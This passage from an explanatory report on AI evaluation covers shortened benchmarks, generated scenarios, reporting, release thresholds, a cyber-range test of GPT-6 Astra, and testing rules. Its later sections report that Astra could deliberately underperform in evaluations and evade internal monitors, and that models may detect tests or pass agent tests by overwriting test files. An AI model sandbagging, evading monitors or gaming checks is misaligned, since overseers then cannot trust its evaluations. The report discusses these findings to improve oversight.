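|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | Right | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| 0.4 | Right | 0.74 | 0.83 |
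| 0.7 | Wrong | 0.44 | 0.76 |

The next item would have a difficulty of about 0.4. Three answers leave a lot of uncertainty, and reducing the standard error to 0.2 would take at least 96 items, even if all were perfectly matched.

Always choosing the most informative item also means reusing the same few items, which matters if they might leak. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) describes how tests of people limit this by using a chosen item only some of the time, so that no item appears too often.

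Adaptive tests are slower because the next item can't be chosen until the model has answered the current one. Evaluators can avoid this delay by giving every model the same short set of items. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) notes that some models will then get items that reveal little about them, so the estimates for those models may be less accurate.

### How well shorter tests work

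*Are We Testing Too Much?* (Ling, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reviews 119 papers on shortening benchmarks and cites evidence that fewer than 20% of the items in benchmarks such as GSM8K and MMLU can give results close to those of the full test. A method called tinyBenchmarks cut MMLU from 14,000 items to 100 with an error of about 2%.

This saving is smaller than it sounds, because a random sample could also be much shorter than 14,000 items. If the 2% is an average error in percentage points, about 255 random items would be as accurate for a model that gets 80% right. Choosing the items carefully therefore saves about 155 items per model, but requires earlier models' results on the whole benchmark. An error of two points is also too large to distinguish models one point apart.

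Agent tests offer less room for savings, since most have only dozens or hundreds of tasks. For eight agent benchmarks, Ndzomga tried keeping only the tasks that earlier agents had passed in 30–70% of attempts. This removed 44–70% of the tasks from seven of them. The eighth, SciCode, had only four tasks in that range, too few for the rule to be useful.

The shorter tests ranked agents much as the full ones did. When agents used a scaffold that had not been used to choose the tasks, the average Spearman correlation with the full ranking was 0.93. Predicting the full scores was harder. Even with the best selection method for each benchmark, the predictions explained only 65% of the variation in scores when the scaffold was new, down from 90%. Ndzomga therefore recommends reporting rankings rather than scores from shortened agent tests.

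The rule's advantage over random selection varied. On Terminal-Bench, which had the most agents, both had an average correlation of 0.98. On Online Mind2Web, the rule reached 0.92 and random selection 0.81. Choosing the hardest tasks was much worse than either, because agents that fail every task can't be ranked against each other. All these correlations are higher than an independent check would give, because the full ranking includes the tasks in the short test.

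*EarlyEval* (2026) keeps all the tasks but stops a run once software can predict whether it will succeed. In tests on three agent benchmarks, this substantially cut the number of steps while preserving rankings and success rates. But evaluators can't see what the agent would have done after the run was stopped, so the method is a poor choice for testing whether agents break rules.

#### New models and rare failures

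Shortened tests are least reliable for models unlike those used to build them. Items matched to last year's models may be three units too easy for this year's, and would then provide less than a fifth of the information they provided about last year's. Ling and colleagues report that methods based on earlier results can lose their advantage over random samples after a large jump in ability. Ndzomga recommends occasionally running the full test to check that the short one still works.

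A shortened test can also drop the items that matter most. If 98% of models give the right deadline for contesting an eviction, that question is almost no use for ranking them under the information formula, but the housing office still needs it for its hard gate. Evaluators should therefore keep hard-gate items in every version of the test.

A short test can also mislead buyers about cost. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* found that testing only tasks of medium difficulty can understate what an agent costs on the full benchmark. A buyer who scaled up the short test's cost to the full number of tasks could therefore budget too little.

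### Generating tests automatically

Shortening a test doesn't help evaluators who want to measure a behaviour that no test covers. Writing hundreds of scenarios by hand can take weeks, so developers increasingly have a model write them. For the housing office, the process might look like this:

1. **Describe the behaviour.** Staff write that the assistant must not assume a missing date, and give examples of replies that do and don't break this rule.
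2. **Write scenarios.** A generator model writes 200 letters from tenants who leave out a date that matters.
3. **Run them.** The assistant answers each letter. In a longer test, another model plays the tenant and replies.
4. **Score the replies.** An AI judge marks whether the assistant assumed a date, after staff have validated the judge against people's labels.
5. **Filter the scenarios.** Staff or software remove duplicates, letters that include the date after all and letters no tenant would write.

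Filtering has to depend on the letters, not on the assistant's replies, or the test can't estimate how often the assistant fails.

In a 2022 study, Perez, Ringer and colleagues had language models write 154 sets of test questions. People who checked samples agreed with 90–100% of the labels. Anthropic has since released two open-source tools that test behaviour in longer conversations. In Petri, released in October 2025, a model probes the tested model for bad behaviour by playing the user and the surrounding software. Bloom, released that December, starts from a description of one behaviour and follows steps much like those above. Anthropic's researchers scored 40 of Bloom's transcripts by hand, and the best AI judge's scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.86 with theirs. In nine cases out of ten, Bloom also distinguished an ordinary model from a version told to behave oddly.

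These results are good evidence that models can write usable questions and recognise clear examples of a behaviour. They don't show that a model misbehaves as often in generated scenarios as in ones written by people or taken from real use. Evaluators can check this by running the model on both kinds of scenario and comparing how often it misbehaves.

Lack of variety is one reason the rates might differ. If the generator's 200 letters are 10 ideas with 20 variations each, and results within an idea have an intraclass correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 10.5, so the letters provide about as much evidence as 19 independent ones. Staff can improve variety by giving the generator a list of topics, kinds of tenant and missing facts, and asking for letters that cover the combinations.

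Generated scenarios can also be unrealistic. A generator may write neat letters in which the missing date is the only problem, while real tenants mix the important fact in with complaints about a neighbour. Staged details may also lead the tested model to identify the scenario as a likely test. Real letters with the date removed would be more convincing.

Errors shared by the models are the hardest to notice. Suppose tenants have 10 days to object, but the generator, the assistant and the judge all learned from websites that list 14. The generator writes 14 into the answer key, the assistant answers 14 and the judge passes it. The assistant gets a perfect score while giving every tenant the wrong deadline. Using models from different developers helps only if they learned different things. It is safer to give the generator and the judge the city's rules and have an officer check a random sample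 of the answer key.

### Reusing other people's results

An evaluator may not need to run a test if someone else has published the results in enough detail. Most published results are a single percentage, without the items a model failed or the settings the evaluators used. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) describes a shared format and public store for evaluation results, built by the EvalEval Coalition. Each record includes who ran the test, which model they used and how, the settings, and what the score means. An optional second file holds the individual prompts, answers and scores. Software converts results from three common harnesses into this format, so contributors don't have to retype them.

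By May 2026 the store held more than 200,000 results, covering 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* reports an estimate that reproducing them would cost up to $370,000, not counting agent tests, reasoning models or repeated runs. Nobody would have rerun all of them, so this figure doesn't measure the money saved.

How much reuse would save depends on how often people repeat one another's tests. Hugging Face, which hosts the store, argues that laboratories, academics and auditors keep paying for the same evaluations. But *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) found that only one party had reported results for 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs it examined. Either duplication is rarer than Hugging Face suggests or most repeated runs go unpublished.

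A model's individual answers may be more valuable than its scores. They show which questions each model passed or failed, which is the data item response theory needs, so a small team could build a short test without first running dozens of models. Ndzomga could study agent benchmarks cheaply only because two leaderboards had published results for each task. Individual answers also help explain why two runs of the same test give different scores. Batzner and colleagues reran some older tests and found that one model had officially scored zero because its responses were empty. In their own run, the model produced text and scored slightly higher.

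Stored results can be reused only if the old and new runs followed the same protocol. The store contains two scores for the model LLaMA 65B on MMLU, 63.7 and 48.8, which differ because the evaluators used different harnesses. For 98% of the results, the store doesn't list which service or software ran the model, so many of them can't safely be combined with new runs. Publishing prompts and answers also makes leaks more likely.

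### Spending the most where the decision is close

Evaluators can combine these savings by giving every model a small test first, then giving only the top models a longer one. Researchers who shortened HELM did this with a method called Flash-HELM.

Suppose the housing office had 12 assistants to compare instead of two. Testing all of them on 400 questions would produce 4,800 replies, which would take 160 hours to score at two minutes each. It could work in stages instead:

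| Stage | Assistants | Questions for each | Hours of scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen on 40 other letters, one question each | 12 | 40 | 16 |
| Run the main test | 4 | 400 | 53 |
| Add 138 new letters for the closest two | 2 | 690 | 46 |

This takes 115 hours and tests the final pair on 218 letters, enough for a good chance of detecting a 4-point gap. Testing everything on the original 80 letters would take longer and could still fail to show which of the top two is better.

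The screening rule has to be lenient because 40 questions give only a rough result. The standard error of the difference between two assistants would be about 6 points, so the office might drop only those more than 13 points behind the leader. An assistant as good as a given rival would score that far below it about 2% of the time, and somewhat more often below the luckiest of 11 rivals. If six assistants pass the screening instead of four, the office should test all six.

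Staff also have to decide in advance when they will check the results and what result would make them stop. If two assistants are equally good and staff test for a difference at the usual 5% level after each fifth of the questions, they have about a 14% chance of wrongly concluding that one is better. Statisticians have developed stricter thresholds for repeated checks. Ling and colleagues warn that even with a valid stopping rule, comparing models that perform similarly may take almost the full test.

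A close result between two assistants may not be worth resolving if they cost the same and neither makes more serious mistakes, because the office loses little by choosing the wrong one. More testing is worthwhile when the apparent leader costs much more. On seven benchmarks, *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* took the agents that offered the best accuracy for their cost and compared each with the next more expensive one. In 27 of 35 comparisons, the data weren't enough to show that the more expensive agent was more accurate.

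## Reporting results and using them to decide on a release or purchase

In the invented example, a housing office manager who took no part in the testing must decide which assistant to buy. If staff report only "82% against 78%", the manager won't know that the 400 questions came from 80 letters, or that another set of letters could put Model B ahead.

### What a report has to contain

Evaluation Cards, released by Reuel and colleagues in June 2026, takes 730 recommendations from 52 papers on how to evaluate AI and groups them into five stages. The right-hand column shows what the housing office might write for each stage.

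| Stage | What to report | The housing office's entry |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Goals, constructs, evidence of validity, how the items came about | A choice between two assistants for tenants' written questions; five questions from each of 80 letters; no telephone enquiries |
| Before execution | Protocol, scoring rules, separate tuning data, checks for leaks | Written rulings on what counts as correct; prompts tuned on 30 other letters; neither vendor saw the test |
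| Execution | Settings, logs, changes during the run, analysis | Model versions, settings and dates; A leads by 4 points, with an interval of −0.6 to 8.6 after grouping by letter |
| Lifecycle | Access to the data, upkeep | Letters stay private, but an outside reviewer may inspect them; staff update the answer key when rules change |
| Reporting and publication | Who did what, what they withheld, how to repeat the test | Names of the officers and the lawyer; excluded questions, with reasons |

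A card covers only part of this, in 28 fields. Software fills most of them from existing databases, because evaluators have rarely kept up with filling in forms by hand. Each score also gets a full path that identifies who reported it, the metric, and the exact set of questions. For example, "GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH" becomes an accuracy of 0.994, reported by Artificial Analysis, on the advanced part of the MATH-500 subset.

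The software then runs four checks on each record: whether someone could rerun the test, how complete the documentation is, who reported the score, and whether that score is comparable with others for the same model. It shows researchers the names of any missing settings and gives other readers a plain sentence, such as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented."

Reuel and colleagues applied the cards to about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. They found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one setting needed to rerun the test. The token limit was missing from 95.6% and the temperature from 93.9%. For agent benchmarks, every result lacked the agent's plan and its limits. When developers and outsiders had both reported on the same model and benchmark, the outsiders' records contained 16.6% of the basic settings on average,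 while the developers' records contained none.

The median benchmark had only 10.7% of the documentation fields filled in. One reason is that only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a matching entry in the database that supplies most of the descriptions. A setting published in a paper but never copied into the store would also count as missing. The figures are therefore better evidence of what a reader can easily find than of what evaluators wrote down.

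More than one organisation had reported the same metric in 181 cases, and the scores differed by more than 5% in 51.9% of them. The cards do not account for sampling error, so some of these differences may be due to chance, especially on small tests. Still, a buyer who finds two organisations' scores for one model on the same metric can expect them to differ by more than 5% about half the time.

A complete card can still describe a bad test, because cards record information without grading it. The manager should also get the assistant's worst replies in full, because no field on the card will show an error such as telling a tenant to stop paying rent.

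### Fixing the rule before the test

A decision rule states in advance which results will lead to which action. Suppose a developer decides that a model needs extra safeguards if it can complete at least 50% of a set of dangerous tasks. In testing, the model completes 66 of 150 tasks, or 44%, with a 95% confidence interval of 36% to 52%.

The model passes if the rule requires only the score to be below 50%, but fails if the rule requires the upper end of the interval to be below 50%. A developer that hasn't chosen between these rules before seeing the score can pick whichever gives the result it wants.

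The rules make very different mistakes. Assuming the tasks are independent, they clear a model this often:

| Model's true success rate | Cleared if the score is below 50% | Cleared if the upper bound is below 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 99% | 72% |
| 44% | 92% | 34% |
| 50% | 47% | 3% |
| 55% | 9% | 0.1% |

Under the first rule, a model exactly at the threshold has almost an even chance of avoiding the safeguards. The second rule nearly always applies them to such a model, but also applies them to two-thirds of models whose true rate is 44%. More tasks would help, because a score of 44% on 263 tasks would satisfy both rules.

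Which rule is better depends on the cost of each mistake. A false alarm delays a useful product or burdens it with safeguards it doesn't need, and a miss releases a dangerous model without them. If q is the probability that the model is over the threshold, F the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss, holding the model back has the lower expected cost when

q > F/(F + M)

A score of 44% on 150 tasks leaves roughly a 7% chance that the model's true rate is 50% or more, assuming every rate was equally likely before the test. Suppose releasing a model with a true rate of 50% or more is 20 times as bad as holding back a model with a lower rate. The developer should then hold a model back if that chance is above 1/21, or about 5%, so it should hold this one back. If the mistaken release is only ten times as bad, the cut-off is about 9% and the developer should release the model. Nobody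 can calculate this ratio exactly for a cyberattack, but developers can at least state the ratio they assume.

The rule must also specify the test version, protocol and budget, since changing any of them can change whether a model meets the threshold. Thresholds that rely on public evidence can also depend heavily on one source. Costa found that 52 of the 71 quantitative findings in an audit of AI progress came from a single METR programme, so an error in that programme's tasks could affect most of the evidence.

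### What no failures can tell you

Some rules allow no failures. If a model fails with probability p on each use, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 independent trials is (1 − p)^300. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 1%, so 300 trials without a failure rule out failure rates above 1% with 95% confidence. The upper bound on the failure rate is approximately 3 divided by the number of trials.

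If a test shows only that a model's failure rate is below 1%, a model used a million times a day could still fail up to 10,000 times a day. The true rate may be far lower, or zero. To lower the upper limit to one failure a day, evaluators would need about three million trials without a failure.

Even the 1% bound requires trials that are independent and resemble real use. It may not hold if the prompts are variations on a few ideas or if the model behaved well because it recognised that it was being tested.

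### Anthropic's threshold for faster research

Leading developers publish safety frameworks, policies that link levels of dangerous ability to the precautions they will take. Anthropic's framework has a threshold for how much AI is accelerating the company's own progress. It applies if the company observes or expects that much acceleration.

In August 2026, Anthropic publicly reported that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite, giving a central estimate just below 2 and calling a higher figure plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

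METR staff then spent eleven weeks examining the question at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens.

METR's main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks. METR estimated that AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the period before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks. METR judged overall that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified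 tasks, but it would not be surprised by a ratio of 1.3 or 3.

The interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so it is unclear whether the factor has reached 2. The factor also includes acceleration from causes other than AI. METR guesses that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration, and taking 80% of the 0.9 increase above 1 gives a factor of about 1.7 from AI alone.

Outsiders can't check much of the evidence behind METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The report discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and any outside evaluator should insist on the same right. Public data can also give a different impression. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*,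 Mowshowitz (2026) notes that someone looking only at released models could argue that progress had jumped once and otherwise kept its old pace.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. But Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that the company had crossed it, based on her reading of the assessment and Anthropic's policy.

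On November 10, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this statement on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

Acting on expectations is sensible because precautions take time to prepare, and a company that waits for proof may act too late. But a forecast is harder to check than a measurement, and Anthropic's August claim about its existing models still stands under this wording. A clearer policy would specify the measure, the level and how to treat uncertainty, so that an outsider with the same data would reach the same answer.

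### OpenAI's "Critical" rating and the Zero Energy test

A model reaches the "Critical" level for cyber capability in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, given only a broad goal.

Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI announced that the model's preliminary test results were too strong to rule out the Critical level. This is close to the upper-bound rule, since it requires evidence of safety. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model on September 3, confirms the Critical rating. OpenAI released the model anyway, with stronger protections against misuse. It also isolated Astra more strictly inside the company, encrypted saved copies, monitored all its activity and required the model to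 pass an alignment evaluation before internal use.

AISI later tested GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on Zero Energy, a simulated company network that took five months to build. Earlier AISI networks contained a deliberate weakness for models to find, but this one had none. In the set-up described in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026), each model started on a machine with network access but no login details. It had to recover a scrambled form of the administrator's password for the research division, and AISI gave it no other guidance.

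Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

Several conditions made the attack easier than it would be in practice:

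- AISI turned off the models' cyber safeguards.
- Automated protection was running, but no person or AI responded to the intrusion.
- A Windows feature that protects stored passwords was off, because it didn't work well in the simulation.
- A mistake in the router's settings let the model reach internal services without first breaking into the outer machines.

The network was also small and had no cloud services or real users. But AISI noted that a bigger budget, a better scaffold or a human partner could have improved the results.

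GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, so its success rate on this network is above about 78%, with 95% confidence. The bound for GPT-6 Astra is similar, but it could be too high if the unfinished runs, which were left out, were going badly. All the runs used the same network, so neither figure measures how often the models would break into others.

AISI concluded that the results support OpenAI's Critical rating for both models. That seems right for the second way to qualify for the rating, since the models devised their own attacks on a hardened network when given a single objective. The router mistake weakens the evidence somewhat, but the models still had to break into the protected services after reaching them.

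The test is much weaker evidence for the first route, which concerns many real systems. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* is more relevant to that route because its FrontierCyber tests use real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63% of the easy challenges and 39% of the hard ones, up from 14% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It solved none in the top category, "Elite". This doesn't contradict the rating, because one route is enough for it.

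### Whether tests can show that a model is safe

Two successful attacks prove that a model can attack, but GPT-5.6 Sol's failures don't prove that it can't, because a better scaffold might have helped it. Some people therefore argue that tests can show that a danger exists but can never rule one out. The zero-failure bound supports this argument, as does OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra, when pushed to do so, could deliberately underperform in evaluations without its monitors noticing. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also say, in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

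The usual reply is that no single test has to show by itself that a system is safe. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, and test results are only part of its evidence. Suppose a model fails on at most 1% of uses and a separate monitor catches 99% of failures. If the monitor is equally good at catching every kind of failure, at most 100 failures in a million uses get through, instead of up to 10,000. Limits on who can use the model may reduce the harm further.

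The assumption about the monitor is the weakest part of this estimate. OpenAI also found that Astra could sometimes evade its internal monitors when asked to perform sabotage tasks. Multiplying the two rates gives far too low a figure if the monitor misses the model's worst failures. Evaluators therefore need to test the safeguards together with the model, using people who are trying to defeat both.

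In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. The report relied on a survey of staff that METR considered too small and badly framed to reveal much about overall risk. When METR reviewed the August report, it disputed whether the models were below the threshold but still agreed that the risk was low. A safety argument can therefore hold despite a disputed measurement if its other evidence is strong.

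A safety claim is more convincing when it is narrow. No test can establish that a model is safe, but evidence can support the claim that a model with particular safeguards and users is unlikely to cause a specific harm before the next review. The claim also needs a date, because new tools or a better scaffold can undermine it even if the model stays the same.

### The housing office decides

In the invented example, the office wrote its purchasing rule before testing. If the assistants cost about the same and make equally serious mistakes, the office will buy the one with the higher score. If one costs much more, the office will buy it only if the interval for its lead in score excludes zero.

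If the prices are similar and the officers find the mistakes equally serious, the office buys Model A, which has roughly a 96% chance of being the better one. If A cost twice as much, the office would buy B given the same results, because the interval of −0.6 to 8.6 points includes zero.

Letting A reply to tenants by itself is a separate decision. A got 18% of the questions wrong, so at first it only drafts replies, and an officer approves each one. Officers will keep checking eviction replies indefinitely because the test has too few eviction letters to show that A reliably gets deadlines right.

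The office's rule is that officers can stop checking drafts on simple repair questions after 300 in a row, each answering a different tenant's letter, contain no serious error. During the run, staff keep planting mistakes to test whether the officers catch them. A clean run would put the rate of serious errors below about 1%. At 40 such replies a day, that could still mean two serious errors in a five-day week, and the manager has to decide beforehand whether the office can accept that. If one serious error turns up in the 300, the upper bound rises to about 1.6% and the officers keep checking.

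## Standards, legal requirements and independent testing

In the invented example, the housing office chose its own test, its own purchasing rule and the point at which officers could stop checking drafts. Whether anyone could have forced the office or its vendor to do this depends on the kind of document that sets the requirement:

| Document | Example | What it can compel |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance | NIST AI 800-2 | Nothing, though a buyer can ask a vendor to follow it |
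| Technical standard | ISO/IEC 42001, on how organisations manage AI | Nothing by itself, but a law or contract can make it compulsory |
| Law | The EU's AI Act | Tests, records and access for officials, with fines for breaches |
| Contract | A city's purchase of an assistant | Whatever the parties agreed, but only between them |

### NIST's draft guidance and its critics

CAISI, a centre within NIST, released the draft of NIST AI 800-2 on January 30, 2026 and accepted comments until March 31. The draft covers automated benchmarks for language models and agents and is written mainly for the technical staff who run them. It divides the work into three stages: defining the objective and choosing benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results.

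No final version seems to have appeared by early December 2026. NIST's statistical report AI 800-3, its TEVV-Athlon draft and its AITE testing service are voluntary too. On November 24, NIST requested comments on another draft, SP 2400-801, in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term a September order told US agencies to use instead of "AI", so CAISI has become CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

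Researchers at Princeton University argue in *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) that accuracy alone says too little about a system. The NIST draft treats the number of runs per item mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The researchers would make repeated runs, reworded prompts and deliberate faults basic requirements. They also warn that a wrong answer key can distort measures of confidence more than accuracy, because an agent that confidently solves a task but is marked wrong will look overconfident. They want reports to state whether an agent will work alone, since 90% accuracy may be enough if a person checks the work but not if nobody does. The researchers are recommending their own framework, and their case is weaker for systems that only answer questions because their data come from agents.

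The National Fair Housing Alliance's (NFHA's) *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), which 18 civil society groups signed, concentrates on the first stage, when evaluators choose what to measure. NFHA had tested whether language models recommend different homes to buyers according to race. It concluded that the most important decisions come at this first stage, because even a well-run test can miss discrimination that nobody set out to look for. Its staff also had to read the raw data to find invented facts and faulty prompts that the automated scoring had missed.

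The letter calls for tests of two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means giving different answers to people who differ only in a characteristic such as race. Disparate impact means harming one group more than another, even under the same rule. The housing office could test for disparate treatment by sending the assistant two messages that differ only in the tenant's name. To test for disparate impact, it could check whether the assistant is wrong more often for tenants who write in a second language.

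The groups also want stricter standards for housing, lending and similar fields, and advice on what to do when a test finds harm. That advice would fill a gap. But they also ask NIST to "require" several things, which it can't do through voluntary guidance.

### The international network's guidance

In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published guidance for third-party evaluators. The network's members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. The guidance builds on NIST AI 800-2 and adds more on elicitation. It also recommends preregistration, which here means agreeing on the experiments and the form of the report before getting access to the model.

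The guidance covers only automated tests that somebody else has built, mostly tests of ability. It leaves out writing new tests, red-teaming, agents, expert assessment, tendencies, human uplift studies and open-world evaluations. It also doesn't explain how to interpret results, so an evaluator could follow every step and still not know whether a score justifies releasing a model. The network leaves open which steps an evaluator with little money should do first, though many of the intended readers are in that position.

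### Technical standards

ISO and IEC, the main international standards bodies, published ISO/IEC 42001 in 2023. It sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI, including who is responsible and how staff assess risks. A vendor's certificate shows that an auditor found a working management system, but not that the vendor's model gives correct answers. ISO and IEC are also developing a separate series on testing AI, numbered 42119.

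In 2025 NIST outlined a testing standard that it hoped to hand over to standards bodies. An organisation following it would define its objectives, derive requirements from them and then choose its methods. NIST acknowledged that some characteristics can be tested in theory but not feasibly in practice. A standard like this would make evaluations easier to audit, but two organisations could follow it and still produce scores that can't be compared.

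European standards matter more because the AI Act gives them legal effect. A company that follows a harmonised standard, one that the EU has formally recognised for this purpose, is presumed to comply with the duties the standard covers. The European bodies writing these standards missed their original 2025 deadline. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk systems, partly because the standards weren't ready.

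### What EU law requires of general-purpose models

The AI Act's strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if training it took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Article 55 requires developers to evaluate these models with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing. The duty took effect in August 2025, but developers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply.

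The EU AI Act doesn't specify a benchmark or a pass mark. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, adds some detail. According to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, Appendix 3 of the Code's safety and security chapter requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means that faults in the method don't undermine the result. An agent test lacks it if agents can pass by overwriting the test files. A cyber test on a simulated network with no defenders may be internally valid, but its external validity is limited because the results may not hold on a defended network. A test is hard to reproduce if its token limit isn't recorded.

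Appendix 3 also calls for independent outside evaluators, with two exceptions. A developer doesn't need them if its model is as safe as one that has already gone through the process, or if it looked early for qualified evaluators and found none. The second exception is understandable while evaluators are scarce, but it makes the requirement weaker the scarcer they are.

The Code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused and must show in some other way that it complies with Article 55. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties on everyone they cover. It can demand documents and evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

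These powers go much further than guidance, but using them will take skill. A developer accused of running a poor evaluation can reply that experts disagree about what makes one good, and experts do disagree on many questions in this field.

### Testing arrangements in the United States

US federal testing relies mainly on agreements. In 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic each agreed to let the centre now called CAISSI test their models before and after release. CAISSI also works with companies that build tests. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. The government chose the subject, and Scale AI worked with CAISSI on the benchmark. Scale tested about 30 models, and the best were roughly 67% accurate. Models usually answered even when they recognised that a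 question could serve a harmful purpose.

Scale describes the benchmark as a way to study how much a model helps a novice. A model's accuracy is only indirect evidence of this, because a novice may misread a correct answer or fail at the laboratory work. A human uplift study would measure this help directly.

A June 2026 executive order called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. In August, the White House finalised a framework for testing models' hacking abilities, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026).

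Critics doubt that the arrangement is voluntary. The order states that it does not require licensing, but on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until July 1. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) argues that the result is licensing in practice.

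That description is about half right. The government's power to pull a model gives developers a strong reason to cooperate with its tests, as a licensing system would, but a licensing system normally also has published criteria and a way to appeal. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release details of its testing framework, so developers may face the pressure of a licensing system without knowing how to qualify for a licence.

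On September 29, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the newest arrangement, a four-point pledge called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The companies promised internal controls and outside audits. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) found no penalties in the text and reports that companies can apparently choose their own evaluators and keep the findings private. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, considers the pledge in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation.

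Under the pledge, the companies have now agreed to hire outside safety auditors by December 31 and have set January dates for control standards and board reviews, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). It is easy to check whether a company has hired an auditor on time, but the deadline does not specify how much the auditor will see.

### Testing duties elsewhere

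California's SB 53, signed in 2025, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. They must also disclose how much third-party evaluators were involved, though a developer that used none can comply by saying so.

New York City's Local Law 144 is narrower but stricter. An employer may use certain automated tools to choose job candidates only if an independent auditor has tested the tools for bias within the previous year and the employer has published a summary of the results.

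China has some of the most specific rules. Public chatbots that could influence public opinion must go through a security assessment. TC260-003, a 2024 technical document that later became the basis for a national standard, sets the pass thresholds. The developer draws at least 300 questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of them. The developer also draws at least 300 questions that the model should answer, and the model may refuse no more than 5% of those. The second limit prevents a model from passing by refusing everything, but a model can still pass after answering 15 of 300 forbidden questions. Many of the forbidden questions are political, so a pass shows compliance with Chinese censorship rules as well as safety.

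### Writing tests into a contract

Buyers of AI systems can set requirements that no law imposes. Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026) argue that US agencies don't need a new AI law to demand more rigorous, continuing evaluation, because existing law on procurement and on measuring government performance already gives them the authority.

The housing office could put these terms in its contract:

- The vendor gives 30 days' notice before changing the model or its instructions, so staff can repeat the test.
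- The office may test the assistant at any time and publish the results.
- The vendor keeps logs of replies and hands them over on request.
- The office can leave without penalty if the assistant fails an agreed test.

The second term matters because a vendor's standard terms may restrict publishing test results. A small city may lack the bargaining power to get all four, but several cities buying together would have a better chance.

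### What makes an outside test trustworthy

An evaluator can work inside a company and still learn very little, a problem summed up by the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026). Suppose a developer claims that its monitor reads everything its agents do. An evaluator can't verify that just by visiting the company and logging in to its systems. The evaluator would need a complete list of where the agents run, and would then have to plant forbidden actions in each place and count how many the monitor catches.

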